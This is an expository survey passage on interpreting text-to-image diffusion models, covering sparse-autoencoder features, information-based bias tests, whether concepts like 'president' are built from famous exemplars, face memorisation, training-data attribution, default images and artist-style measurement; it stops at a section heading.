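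Surkov and colleagues also transferred features between images. In one example, they generated "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same prompt with "bunny" from the same noise. They subtracted some of the bunny's features, added some of the pig's, and got an animal with traits of both. They repeated this with 296 pairs of prompts in nine categories, such as changing an object, a pose or a style. In eight categories, transferring autoencoder features produced pictures that matched the new prompt better than transferring individual neurons did, for the same amount of change to the picture. Transferring autoencoder features also worked better than copying the full activations, but they call this simple copying "highly effective", and the more features they transferred, the closer the result came to it. The autoencoder's advantage is that it can transfer part of an activation.

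The experiment also showed that features from one block mattered most for objects and details, while features from another mattered most for colour, material, background and style. If "painter" brings in an artist's style, the features responsible are probably in the second block.

### Features over time and in transformers

The autoencoders trained on SDXL Turbo's one-step process also worked in its four-step process and in the original SDXL, which takes 20 steps. But a dictionary learned from one step doesn't show when a feature enters the image. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier solutions. Tinaz and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each step and then related the features, while Huang and colleagues used one dictionary that takes the step number into account.

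Yeung and colleagues instead make each feature a path through the whole process. The difficulty is that most of an activation carries over from the step before, so an autoencoder would spend its features on what stays the same. They therefore fit a linear prediction of each activation $a_i$ from the previous one and keep only the remainder:

$$r_i = a_i - (W_i\, a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

If a wing appears at the third step and then persists, it shows up in one remainder instead of in every later activation. The team tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 50,000 training images and six points from a 50-step process. Their autoencoder explained 31% of the variance in the remainders, compared with 18% for one trained on the unaltered activations, but it explained less of the variance in the activations themselves (47% against 58%).

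They also switched the prompt partway through generation, and report that the few features that changed most showed when the switch happened. This result can be checked because the time of the switch is known, whereas there is never a known right answer when a person names a feature from its images. The same approach might show whether the bird and the machine in a picture of "a crane" appear at the same generation step.

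In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 150 sparse autoencoders on two one-step diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, varying the layer, the type of autoencoder and the preparation of the data. Accurate reconstruction was a poor sign of a useful dictionary of features. One autoencoder explained 99.97% of the variance in the activations but used only 1.5% of its features.

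D-Scope matches features to descriptions automatically. For each feature, it collects the 64 image patches, each from a different image, where the feature's coefficient is highest. SigLIP 2, a network that matches pictures with text much as CLIP does, turns these patches into one average vector. When a user enters "red dress", D-Scope selects the feature whose average vector best matches the phrase. It can first subtract the vector for "dress" from the vector for "red dress" to avoid picking a feature for dresses in general. It then adds the chosen feature within the area of the dress at every step.

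Xu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 edits. They compared using a single feature with using the full difference in activations between the original image and one generated from a prompt for the desired result. With the best dictionary, a single feature achieved 86% of the full difference's gain on SANA-Sprint and 78% on Nitro. That is a lot for one feature out of thousands, but they used SigLIP 2 both to choose the feature and to score the result, which may favour D-Scope.

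Subtracting "dress" improved the match with the description for every dictionary, but it didn't consistently preserve the rest of the picture. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because they select a feature by the patches that activate it, while its side effects depend on what it adds to the network. For example, a feature that responds to red dresses may have effects other than making dresses red.

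### Starting from a named concept

An unsupervised autoencoder may have no feature for the concept a researcher cares about, or may spread it over several. CASL, a method by He and colleagues, adds supervision. It first trains an ordinary autoencoder, then trains a linear map from the autoencoder's coefficients to a change in the activations, using CLIP to measure whether the edited picture better matches a concept such as "smiling". CASL treats the features with the largest weights in this map as the concept's features.

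The tests of CASL used diffusion models for faces, churches and animals, and measured precision as the change in a classifier's score for the target attribute divided by the average change in its scores for other attributes. For smiling, CASL scored 4.47 and the best competing method scored 3.36. For "big nose", the scores were 1.06 and 1.04, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.8, so there was practically no difference. Because the trained map also supplies the direction of the edit, a convincing smile shows only that the coefficients contain enough information to construct one, not that the model has a smile feature of its own.

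In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) listed the concepts they wanted to represent before training, such as blond hair, blue eyes or sitting on a horse. They gave each concept its own block of ten coefficients, which stay at zero unless the prompt includes that concept. They then trained a decoder to rebuild about 1,500 prompt embeddings from Stable Diffusion 3.5. Swapping brown hair for blond worked in all of the more than 50 images they inspected, including combinations absent from the training set, though they caution that hair colour may be an easy case. Because the concepts are chosen in advance, every part has a name from the start, but the method can't reveal associations that nobody listed.

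*ESSI* (Baker, 2026) compares five ways of choosing features for the same 20 objects in SDXL Turbo. The removal score is the average of the share of pictures that lose the target object and the share of other pictures that keep theirs, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. With the strength tuned by search, SAeUron, an earlier concept-removal method, scored 0.96. Baker's own method, ESSI, scored 0.91 and needed roughly 9,000 times less computation to choose the features.

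CASL scored 0.50, no better than leaving the pictures unedited. When Baker used it to insert objects, its precision was at most 0.64, meaning it changed the classifier's scores for other objects more than the score for the target. Baker notes that both the model and the concepts differed from those in the CASL paper. Still, CASL's success with smiles and noses evidently doesn't guarantee that it will work on objects such as horses and sandwiches.

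### Different runs, different features

An account of what a concept consists of depends on whether the features belong to the image model or to the particular autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on language models. They trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then paired each feature from one run with its best match in another, and counted it as shared if the two pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both encoder and decoder).

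In Llama 3 8B, two training runs of an autoencoder with 131,000 features shared only 30% of their features. In Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, two runs shared 42%. Even among nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the others.

Some features that appeared in only one of the two autoencoder training runs still had a clear meaning. For example, one run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automatic test rated this description as accurate. The closest feature in the other run responded to fragments inside longer words.

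We can only infer whether dictionaries for image models are equally unstable. Surkov and colleagues and Yeung and colleagues both use variants of TopK, which keeps only the largest coefficients, and Paulo and Belrose found this type less stable than the older ReLU type. But smaller dictionaries overlapped more, and the dictionaries for image models are much smaller than the one for Llama. Paulo and Belrose also point out that the training objective has many local optima, so stability isn't mathematically guaranteed. Conceptor's word lists have a similar ambiguity.

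Paulo and Belrose propose treating the features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list that the model itself uses. On this view, a feature is worth including if switching it on or off has a predictable effect. That is a good defence of autoencoders as editing tools. If changing a feature reliably removes horses from pictures, it doesn't matter that another run would have divided the activations differently.

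That defence is weaker when the question is what "president" is made of, because the answer depends on the run. A researcher could also require that the same part turn up in several runs, and that the picture change when the part is switched off while the model processes "president". Switching it on in some other picture shows only that the later layers respond to it. Even the practical case for autoencoders isn't settled, since copying full activations did so well in the tests by Surkov and colleagues. Baker also allows that individual activations may be less mixed than people assume, in which case autoencoders might be unnecessary.

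### Information that two words share

Zawar, Dewan and colleagues (2024), in *DiffusionPID*, analyse how two words of a prompt work together, mainly in Stable Diffusion 2.1. They start from the information that a word $y$ gives about an image $x$, which measures how much more probable the image becomes when the model receives the word. They estimate it from the denoiser:

$$i(y;x) = \log\frac{p(x\mid y)}{p(x)} \approx \frac{1}{2}\int \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \hat\varepsilon(x_\alpha) - \hat\varepsilon(x_\alpha\mid y)\big\rVert^2\, d\alpha$$

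Here $x_\alpha$ is the image with noise at level $\alpha$, and $\hat\varepsilon$ is the estimate of that noise, made without and with the word. The more the word changes the estimate, the more information it provides. The calculation works for each location separately, so it also produces a map of where the word matters.

The information from two words together has four components. Redundancy $r$ is what both words provide. The uniqueness of each word, $u_1$ or $u_2$, is what it provides and the other doesn't. Synergy $s$ arises only from the combination. If $i_1$ and $i_2$ are the amounts for the separate words and $i_{12}$ the amount for both together, then

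$$r = \min(h_1, h_2) - \min(h_1 - i_1,\; h_2 - i_2)$$

$$u_1 = i_1 - r, \qquad u_2 = i_2 - r, \qquad s = i_{12} - r - u_1 - u_2$$

The surprisal of a word, $h = -\log p(y)$, is larger for rarer words. The image model doesn't supply $p(y)$, so Zawar and colleagues take it from BERT, a language model that predicts missing words.

In an invented example, "male" provides 2 bits of information about a picture of a male doctor, "doctor" provides 3, and the two together provide 4. The surprisal is 3 bits for "male" and 5 for "doctor". The redundancy is then $r = \min(3,5) - \min(3-2,\;5-3) = 3 - 1 = 2$. The uniqueness is 1 for "doctor" and 0 for "male", which on its own adds nothing that "doctor" doesn't already provide. The synergy is 1.

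Zawar and colleagues used redundancy to test whether the model associates occupations with a gender. They paired each of 188 occupations with "male" and with "female", generated an image for each prompt from the same seed, and compared the redundancies between gender word and occupation, scaled to run from 0 to 1 across the dataset. If "male" is far more redundant with "doctor" than "female" is, they conclude that the model associates doctors with men.

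| Occupation | Redundancy with "male" | Redundancy with "female" |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.871 | 0.090 |
| Plumber | 0.605 | 0.038 |
| Surgeon | 0.539 | 0.055 |
| Police officer | 0.390 | 0.091 |
| Carpenter | 0.365 | 0.093 |
| Judge | 0.304 | 0.286 |
| Soldier | 0.250 | 0.136 |
| Babysitter | 0.240 | 0.531 |
| Teacher | 0.098 | 0.419 |
| Average of all 188 | 0.286 | 0.194 |

The pattern follows familiar stereotypes, but each figure appears to be based on a single image, so the exact value for any one occupation deserves little weight. The figures also aren't proportions, so 0.871 doesn't mean that 87% of the doctors are men.

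#### What BERT contributes

In the basic version of the method, BERT's input is only a blank with no surrounding words. Because "male" and "doctor" never appear together in that input, any stereotype BERT has learned about them can't be mistaken for the image model's. BERT's output still depends on how common each word is, and this alone can change the result.

Suppose "female" replaces "male" in the example. It still provides 2 bits, and the pair still provides 4, but the surprisal of "female" is 5 bits. The redundancy is now $5 - \min(5-2,\;5-3) = 3$, although the image model treats both genders identically. The uniqueness of "female" is $2 - 3 = -1$. The underlying theory permits negative values, but a redundancy larger than all the information "female" provides is not an overlap in the ordinary sense.

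The contrast between occupations probably holds despite this objection. "Male" and "female" keep the same probabilities throughout, so a difference in how common the words are would not easily make doctors and teachers lean in opposite directions. The objection matters more for the averages. Zawar and colleagues interpret the lower average for "female" as a bias against generating women in any occupation, but BERT's word probabilities could have produced part of the gap.

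The same applies to the ethnicity test, where "Black" had an average redundancy of 0.133, and "Asian", "Caucasian" and "Hispanic" had averages between 0.233 and 0.255. "Black" is also the name of a colour, so BERT probably rates it as more common than "Caucasian", and this formula often gives more common words a lower redundancy. Repeating the test with equal probabilities for all four words would show how much of the difference remains.

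A conditional version of the method gives BERT the rest of the prompt. Removing the two words from "male doctor" leaves no context, but for "he swung a baseball bat" BERT receives "he swung a", and its learned associations about what people swing can affect the result.

#### Homonyms and fused objects

To study homonyms, Zawar and colleagues used chatbots to help write 121 pairs of prompts. Each pair used one word in two senses. They expected high synergy between the homonym and the word that settles its meaning, since neither word alone provides the right picture. In their examples, "bat" had high synergy with "baseball" and low synergy with "he" and "swung", and the model drew sports equipment. For "mole", the model drew the animal even when the prompt mentioned a coworker, and the synergy was low.

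They show the homonym results through examples and give no overall success rate. Low synergy also describes the failure more than it explains it. It shows that the word "coworker" had little effect on the picture, but not which part of the network failed to use it. Substituting the definitions gives $s = i_{12} - i_1 - i_2 + r$, so the synergy also depends on BERT's probabilities.

Redundancy was high in the region where "cat" and "elephant" merged into one animal, and Zawar and colleagues conclude that the model confuses the two concepts. They also checked some redundant words by deleting them. In a prompt with a laptop and a mouse, removing "mouse" barely changed the image, while removing "laptop" changed it drastically. This check is some of the best evidence in the paper because it doesn't depend on BERT.

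### Do the methods agree?

It is hard to tell whether the methods find the same parts, because they answer different questions. DiffusionPID can test whether "doctor" already implies "male", but only if the prompt includes "male". An autoencoder can find a part that nobody suspected, but someone then has to work out what it represents. Conceptor and DiffusionPID would be easy to compare on Stable Diffusion 2.1, but Zawar and colleagues instead compared DiffusionPID with attention maps and simpler measures of information. A useful trial would take one word, such as "doctor", and check whether removing male-related words from Conceptor's list changes the same pictures as switching off the matching autoencoder features.

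Of the four kinds of structure, style has received the most attention. Surkov and colleagues include it in their edits, Xu and colleagues suppress styles with single features, and LouvreSAE uses autoencoders specifically for artistic style. DiffLens searches autoencoder features for social biases. For word senses, the evidence here comes from DiffusionPID, which works with whole words. An autoencoder gives each feature a separate coefficient at every location, so it could add to this evidence by showing whether bird features and machine features are active in the same place.

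The existing tests are poorly suited to exemplars. The edits by Surkov and colleagues cover objects, poses, colours, materials, backgrounds and styles, and Baker's targets are 20 kinds of object, so neither has a category for particular people. D-Scope also indexes only features with patches from at least 64 different images, so it would exclude a feature for one politician's face unless that face appeared often enough in the sample.

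## Concepts built from famous examples

Conceptor's word list for "president" consists mostly of presidents' names. Chefer and colleagues conclude that Stable Diffusion represents some concepts mainly through exemplars, which are well-known instances of the category, and that it generates images by interpolating between them. On this account, the man in a picture of "a president" has some of Obama's features and some of Trump's.

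A generated president could look familiar for other reasons. The model may have learned a prototype, an average president who need not match any real one. It may be reproducing a memorised photograph. Or the picture may be a default image that the model produces for many unrelated prompts it can't interpret.

### Exemplars and prototypes in psychology

Eleanor Rosch argued in the 1970s that people organise categories around their most typical members. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, and people recognise it as a bird more quickly. Later models usually treated the prototype as an average of the category's members. Medin and Schaffer (1978) proposed that people remember individual members and compare a new item with each of them, so they don't need an average.

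Nosofsky (1986) developed this idea into a more general model. With two categories, the probability that a person puts an item $x$ in category $A$ is

$$P(A \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{a \in A} s(x,a)}{\sum_{a \in A} s(x,a) + \sum_{b \in B} s(x,b)}, \qquad s(x,y) = e^{-c\,d(x,y)}$$

Here $d(x,y)$ is the distance between two items, measured on features such as size or colour, and $c$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Every remembered member contributes, but close ones count far more than distant ones. A prototype model can use the same formula with only one term per category, the item's similarity to the category's average.

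The two theories disagree when a category has no members near its average. Suppose (the figures are invented) that someone knows two birds of species A, with beaks of 1 and 9 cm, and two of species B, with beaks of 6 and 8 cm. A new bird has a beak of 5 cm, exactly the average for A. With $c = 1$, the prototype model compares it with the two averages, 5 and 7 cm, and gives A a probability of $1/(1+e^{-2}) \approx 0.88$. The exemplar model compares it with all four birds:

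$$P(A \mid x) = \frac{e^{-4}+e^{-4}}{e^{-4}+e^{-4}+e^{-1}+e^{-3}} \approx 0.08$$

Under the exemplar model, the new bird more likely belongs to B, because one B bird's beak is only 1 cm longer than the new bird's, while both A birds' beaks differ from it by 4 cm. Medin and Schaffer's experiments also supported the exemplar model, because people learned an item with close neighbours in its own category more easily than an item nearer to the category's average.

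These theories describe how people classify things, whereas an image model generates them, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests what to look for. If the model builds "a president" from exemplars, the faces it generates from many seeds should resemble particular presidents. If it uses a prototype, the faces should vary around an average that resembles nobody in particular. Interpolations fall between these two cases, and they get closer to an average as more people are mixed in. A blend of Obama and Trump might still resemble both men, but an equal blend of seven presidents would be hard to distinguish from a prototype. Conceptor's output is ambiguous in the same way, because it adds the names together into one vector.

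### The names behind five concepts

Chefer and colleagues give these names as the exemplars for five concepts:

| Concept | Names in the decomposition |
|---|---|
| President | Obama, Trump, Biden, Nixon, Lincoln, Clinton, Washington |
| Composer | Schubert, Beethoven, Chopin, Mozart, Brahms, Wagner |
| Rapper | Tupac, Drake, Khalifa, Weekend, Khaled, Eminem, Wayne |
| Movie star | Aubrey, Bourne, Lucille, Gloria, Marilyn, Monroe, Oswald |
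| Basketball player | Kobe, LeBron, Shaq, Bryant, Jordan, Donovan, Kyrie |

Some entries are ambiguous because the lists contain only single tokens. "Lucille", which Chefer and colleagues interpret as Lucille Ball, is just a first name, and "Aubrey" and "Gloria" could refer to many people. "Bourne" is probably the hero of a film series, so a character rather than a star. "Washington" and "Jordan" are also places. A token's effect in the weighted sum can also differ from its usual meaning, as with "link" in the list for "bridge".

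Chefer and colleagues tested how much the names matter by removing them from the lists and regenerating the images. They report that the reconstructions got much worse, but they show this only in pictures, without a score. They also don't compare it with removing other words of the same total weight. Names dominate these lists, so removing them takes away most of the sum, and the images would probably get worse whatever the words meant. A better test for "president" would replace the seven names with those of equally famous men of similar ages who never held the office, then retrain the coefficients. If film actors' names worked as well, the presidents' identities would not matter much.

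The other evidence is a single image in which removing "Trump" made the president resemble Obama. The change suggests that "Trump" contributes something to the face. Chefer and colleagues call it a direct demonstration of interpolation, and suggest that diffusion models can memorise by mixing people as well as by copying single pictures. But they judged the resemblance by eye, and because the weighted sum also includes "Obama", removing "Trump" could be expected to make Obama's features more prominent.

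The five concepts are also selected examples. Only "composer" and "rapper" are among the 188 concepts in Conceptor's main evaluation, so the average scores don't cover the other three. The evaluation did include "politician" and "leader", as well as professions such as "dentist" and "accountant", but Chefer and colleagues don't report how many of the 188 lists consist mainly of names. Few dentists are famous, so most of the lists probably don't.

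### Names as shorthand for a look

A name may be an efficient way to describe a look. "Obama" is one of only 50 words, but it can bring with it a dark suit, a flag, an approximate age and the style of a press photograph. The composers are the best example. Portraits of Schubert, Chopin and Brahms show nineteenth-century men in formal dress, so their names could supply the period, the clothes and the look of an old portrait. A picture of "a composer" could depend on all of these without resembling any particular person.

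Image generators can also produce a celebrity's likeness from a description that leaves out the name. *Position* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested six generators, including Stable Diffusion 2.1, with face matching and found that this happened more often for more famous people. *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar effect for one film star and attributes it to the overlap of features that are each common on their own. Unlike "a president", however, these descriptions each point to one individual.

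*Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) used more ordinary prompts. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, everyday phrases associated with products such as T-shirts produced real people whom the researchers could identify in the original product photographs, although the prompts apparently didn't name them. Each of these people seems to come from a particular product picture, which is closer to memorisation than to a category built from several famous members.

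### Which faces a model knows

An exemplar can shape a picture only if the model has learned what that person looks like. Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *NAMESAKES*, tested this for 1,269 public figures from Wikipedia, ranging from world-famous to obscure. They used four models, SDXL, SDXL Turbo and two versions of FLUX.1, and generated four images for each name. ArcFace, a face-recognition network, turned each face into a vector of length 1. They then calculated the average cosine similarity between the four generated faces, $e_1$ to $e_4$, and a real photograph $g$ of the person:

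$$s_{\text{real}} = \frac{e_1 \cdot g + e_2 \cdot g + e_3 \cdot g + e_4 \cdot g}{4}$$

The score is high when the model reproduces the real person and low when it generates a new face, probably based on the gender or ethnicity that the name suggests.

In all four models, more famous people tended to score higher, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.53. The SDXL models reproduced faces more faithfully than the FLUX models. For the actor Casey Wilson, for example, both SDXL models scored above 0.37 and both FLUX models below 0.07.

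Alper and colleagues also looked for signs of memorisation that require no photograph of the person. They altered each name slightly to get a plausible name that probably belonged to nobody famous, so "Jodie Foster" became "Jolie Fuster". The four images of a memorised person should resemble one another, while the images for an unfamiliar name should vary more. They measured this variation, called dispersion, as

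$$\delta = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} \lVert e_i - \bar e \rVert^2$$

where $\bar e$ is the average of the four face vectors. Unfamiliar names should also lead to generic faces that resemble each other, so the second measure compares each name's average face with the most similar average face for any other name.

Together, the two measures explained 58% of the variation in similarity to the real photographs for SDXL, and between 33% and 44% for the other models. They also separated real names from altered ones in SDXL with an AUC of 0.86, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. For the more famous half of the names, the AUC rose to 0.95. The measures could barely distinguish the most obscure tenth from the altered names, as expected if the models had never learned those faces.

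Face recognition is less reliable for some groups than for others. In one study, its similarity scores had a correlation of 0.74 with human raters' judgements for White faces but only 0.36 for Asian faces.

Every prompt in the study named a person, so the results show that SDXL has learned many famous faces, but not that it uses them when asked for "a president". To test this with the same approach, a researcher could generate several hundred images of "a president" and compare each face with photographs of real presidents and of other men matched for age and ethnicity. If the model's concept of "president" is built from exemplars, the generated faces should match the real presidents better.

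A mixture of many people would be harder to detect. If the vectors of $n$ people are at right angles and the model blends them equally, the result has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{n}$ with each person's vector. Assuming the model has learned every face perfectly, the similarity is 0.71 for two people and 0.38 for seven. Generated likenesses score well below 1 even when the prompt names the person, so the similarity to each person in a seven-way blend might be too low to detect.

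FLUX may have exemplars despite its low scores. Alper and colleagues mention informal speculation that its developers rewrote the training captions or removed people's names from them. If they did, the training set might still contain many photographs of the same presidents, with captions such as "a man in a suit at a podium". The model could then rely on those faces without connecting them to names, and a method that searches for names would miss them.

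An exemplar must also appear in enough training images. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) compared how often people and art styles appeared in two training datasets with how well three models imitated them. It estimates that a model needs between 200 and 600 images to imitate a face or a style. Unlike most accountants, presidents and film stars easily pass this threshold, and a few of them probably account for a large share of the pictures in their category.

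### Tracing an image to its training data

Names in the vocabulary don't show which training images mattered. "Obama" might help rebuild pictures of "a president" even if the model learned the category largely from company presidents and heads of state whom few people would recognise. Training-data attribution tries to identify the images that mattered. It counts an image as influential if removing it from the training set would make the model worse at generating the picture in question.

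*Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2025) speeds up attribution by unlearning, a method that adjusts the model to forget a generated picture, then checks which training images it reconstructs less well. A system trained to predict the resulting ranking of training images from image and text features reduces the time per picture from more than two hours to 19 milliseconds.

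They checked the predictions on a model trained on 100,000 captioned photographs. For each of 110 generated pictures, they removed the training photographs ranked most influential, retrained the model from scratch and generated the picture again from the same noise. The change in loss measures how much worse the new model was at reconstructing the original picture.

| Images removed | Increase in loss, top-ranked images | Increase in loss, random images | CLIP similarity to the original picture, top-ranked | CLIP similarity to the original picture, random |
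|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0053 | 0.0035 | 0.737 | 0.786 |
| 1,000 | 0.0064 | 0.0035 | 0.705 | 0.785 |
| 4,000 | 0.0094 | 0.0035 | 0.605 | 0.785 |

A small part of the training set can therefore have a large effect on one picture. But retraining Stable Diffusion for every test would take far too much compute, so for version 1.4 Wang and colleagues could only check whether the fast ranking agreed with the slow one. They also found that the slow method's scores for this model followed text similarity more than image similarity. For "a president", the slow method might rank photographs highly because their captions mention presidents, whatever the faces look like. The fast system also learns only the order of the images, so, as they acknowledge, it can't show whether the influence is concentrated or spread out. The exemplar claim requires a few people to account for much of the influence.

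Park, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-TRAK*, trace one concept within a picture instead of the whole picture. For a pencil drawing of Pikachu, ordinary attribution tends to find other pencil drawings. Concept-TRAK compares the denoiser's noise estimates for "pencil drawing of Pikachu" and "pencil drawing", and uses the difference as the direction that represents Pikachu. It then scores each training image $x^i$ by

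$$\mathcal{I}(x^i, c) = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}}(c)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(x^i)$$

One gradient describes how the model's weights would have to change to strengthen the concept, and the other describes how they would have to change to reproduce the training image. The matrix $H$ adjusts for how sensitive the training loss is to each weight. A high score means learning the image would also strengthen the concept.

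The method can examine a concept in general or as it appears in one picture. When Park and colleagues applied it to "dog" in a picture of a bulldog-like dog, it found images of bulldogs. The same analysis of "president" could show whether a picture of a president who resembles Obama depends on photographs of Obama.

A generated picture's resemblance to a training image does not prove that the training image influenced it. Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, built small image generators that each average the output of a group of diffusion models, usually 22. They trained each model on a different but overlapping part of the data. To remove a training image's influence, they switched off every model trained on it. They chose the parts so that at least one model trained on each other image always stayed on. With small training sets, the most influential images tended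 to look like the generated picture. With larger sets, this resemblance weakened, and some pictures did not depend on any single training image.

This result doesn't rule out exemplars, though it may seem to favour prototypes. Dai and Gifford removed only one source at a time. A large training set may contain thousands of photographs of Obama, so removing any one of them would change little even if his face were essential to "a president". A decisive experiment would have to remove every picture of him.

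### Copies of training images

*You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) uses "memorisation" for verbatim or near-verbatim copies of training examples. Alper and colleagues use it more broadly, to include learning a person's appearance well enough to draw them in new pictures. Exemplars require only memorisation in this broader sense. A model could draw Obama on a mountain, in a pose and clothes that appear in no existing photograph, and still be using him as an exemplar.

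Most of the well-known evidence of copying concerns early diffusion models. In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022), Somepalli and colleagues compared generated pictures with training images. According to Chefer and colleagues, that study showed memorisation for less than 2% of Stable Diffusion's images. Carlini and colleagues recovered training images from diffusion models in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023). According to *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, earlier extractions of images of real people generally relied on prompts that asked for those people.

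Later research has tried to explain and prevent the copying. *You Don't Need All That Attention* builds on evidence that particular "trigger" tokens cause it, and reduces it during generation, without retraining the model. With a memorised prompt, the denoiser's normal guidance leads towards the associated training image. But steering too strongly away from the prompt can make the picture lose its structure or its connection to the text.

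Alper and colleagues also cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that memorised prompts steer generation in directions that depend less on the seed. This helps distinguish copies from exemplars. If "a president" triggered a copy, many seeds should produce nearly the same photograph, with the same pose and background, whereas reliance on exemplars should produce the same few people in different poses and settings.

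### Default images

*An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when Midjourney, a commercial image generator, can't interpret a prompt. It defines default images as visually similar images produced by dissimilar prompts. For example, the Tagalog word "pagpag" refers to a dish made from leftovers scavenged from rubbish dumps, but as a prompt it can produce a painting of a woman with a cloud covering her face.

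Simonen and colleagues first wrote prompts that seemed likely to cause such failures, sorted the results by hand and identified ten default images. They then grouped more than 750,000 images made from prompts by Midjourney users by visual similarity, and looked for groups whose prompts had little in common. This revealed consistent default images across unrelated prompts. Their released dataset contains 189,432 prompts and 757,728 images, but these are only candidates, so the total doesn't show how common default images are. They expect that most users won't encounter default images, because long prompts usually contain familiar words that determine the picture.

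They compare default images to mode collapse, a failure in which a generative model produces less variety than expected. To explain the cause, they describe the model's internal space as a landscape where familiar concepts are hills that attract the generation process. When a prompt contains nothing familiar, the model samples from the plains between them. The metaphor is plausible, but outside researchers can't inspect Midjourney's internals or training data to confirm it.

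Exemplars and default images both make the same picture content recur. A default image appears because the word has little effect, whereas an exemplar appears because the model strongly associates the word with a person. For example, Simonen and colleagues note that adding "trump", or even just "donald", to a Midjourney prompt can bring a US president into many different scenes.

A researcher has to compare prompts to tell them apart. If the face that recurs in pictures of "a president" also appears for "a dentist" and for invented names, it is probably the model's default face for a middle-aged man.

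## Artists' styles behind prompts that name no artist

"Monet" appears in Conceptor's list for "painter", much as "Obama" appears in the list for "president", but it could affect a picture in two ways. It could change how the person at the easel looks, which would make Monet an exemplar, or how the canvas looks, which would mean the model is using Monet's style although the prompt never mentions him.

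*Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* (Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) defines style as the global characteristics of an image that people identify with an artist or movement, such as colour, brushwork, composition and perspective. *LouvreSAE* (Panda, Fein and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition that a program can apply, in which style is whatever stays the same across a model's representations of an artist's works and content is whatever varies. This definition only works if the sampled works have varied subjects, because if every painting shows water lilies, the lilies count as style.

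Conceptor's list for "painter" includes both "Monet" and "Impressionism". A movement such as Impressionism is broader than one artist's style. Alfred Sisley was also an Impressionist, so a picture can look Impressionist without drawing on Monet's style in particular.

### One hundred painters

Chefer and colleagues generated 100 test images for "painter" with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and applied single-image decomposition to each, removing words from the list for as long as the picture stayed nearly the same. In 67 of the 100 images, at least one famous artist's name was among the words that remained. When they removed the artists' names too, the canvas in some of their examples showed an entirely different painting, while in others the painting disappeared from the picture.

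The figure of 67 is hard to interpret without knowing how many artists' names the full list contained. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 10 of the 50 words are artists' names and that five words remain for each image. If those five were a random selection, the probability that at least one is a name would be

$$1 - \binom{40}{5}\Big/\binom{50}{5} \approx 0.69$$

Names would then remain in about 69 of 100 images even if they mattered no more than any other word. The similarity threshold is also so strict that an image the full list reproduces poorly keeps almost all its words, and so counts towards the 67 however little the names contribute.

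As in the experiment with presidents' names, Chefer and colleagues didn't remove other words of equal total weight for comparison, such as words for brushes or canvas. They judged the changes by eye and didn't report how often the painting changed or how often it disappeared.

The count covers only one concept, and choosing "painter" probably made the result more likely, since captions that mention painters often name one. "Sculptor" or "illustrator" would have been a useful second case, as would "a painting of a harbour", where the style affects the whole image instead of a canvas in the background.

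### Measuring style without a vocabulary

To tell whether the canvas looks like a Monet, a researcher has to compare it with Monet's paintings, because a list of words can't show the resemblance. The measure used for the comparison has to respond to style more than to subject.

Somepalli and colleagues built such a measure, called CSD. They began with 12 million captioned images with high automatic aesthetic scores and searched the captions for the names of artists, movements and media. After removing duplicates and very common terms such as "picture", they had 511,921 images with 3,840 style tags.

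They then adapted CLIP's image network to this collection. For two images $i$ and $j$, let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity of their vectors, and let $\hat s_{ij}$ be 1 if they share a tag and 0 if they don't. The main part of the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MCL}} = -\,\hat s_{ij}\,\log\frac{\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq j}\exp(s_{ik}/\tau)}$$

Training lowers this loss by making images with a shared tag more similar to each other than to the rest of the batch. The constant $\tau$, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the closest images. A second part of the loss trains the network to give nearly the same vector to an image and to a flipped, rotated or resized copy. Networks for recognising objects usually also learn to ignore blur and colour changes, but Somepalli and colleagues did not train theirs to do this because these changes alter the style.

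To score a generated image $g$ against an artist, they average the vectors of the artist's $n$ paintings $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and take the dot product:

$$\text{score}(g) = f(g)\cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)$$

The measure was tested on WikiArt, a collection of about 80,000 artworks by 1,119 artists. For each of 16,006 paintings, it was used to find the most similar painting among the remaining 64,090. The match was by the same artist in 64.6% of cases, compared with 59.4% for the unadapted CLIP network and 0.09% for guessing. Most of the errors were between artists of the same movement, such as matching Monet with Sisley or Gustave Loiseau, and Picasso with Georges Braque.

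They also asked 30 people without art training to pick which of four pictures was by the same artist as a given painting. The participants did worse than most of the automatic measures, which is a reason not to rely on judgements by eye in the painter experiment.

#### Which artists Stable Diffusion can imitate

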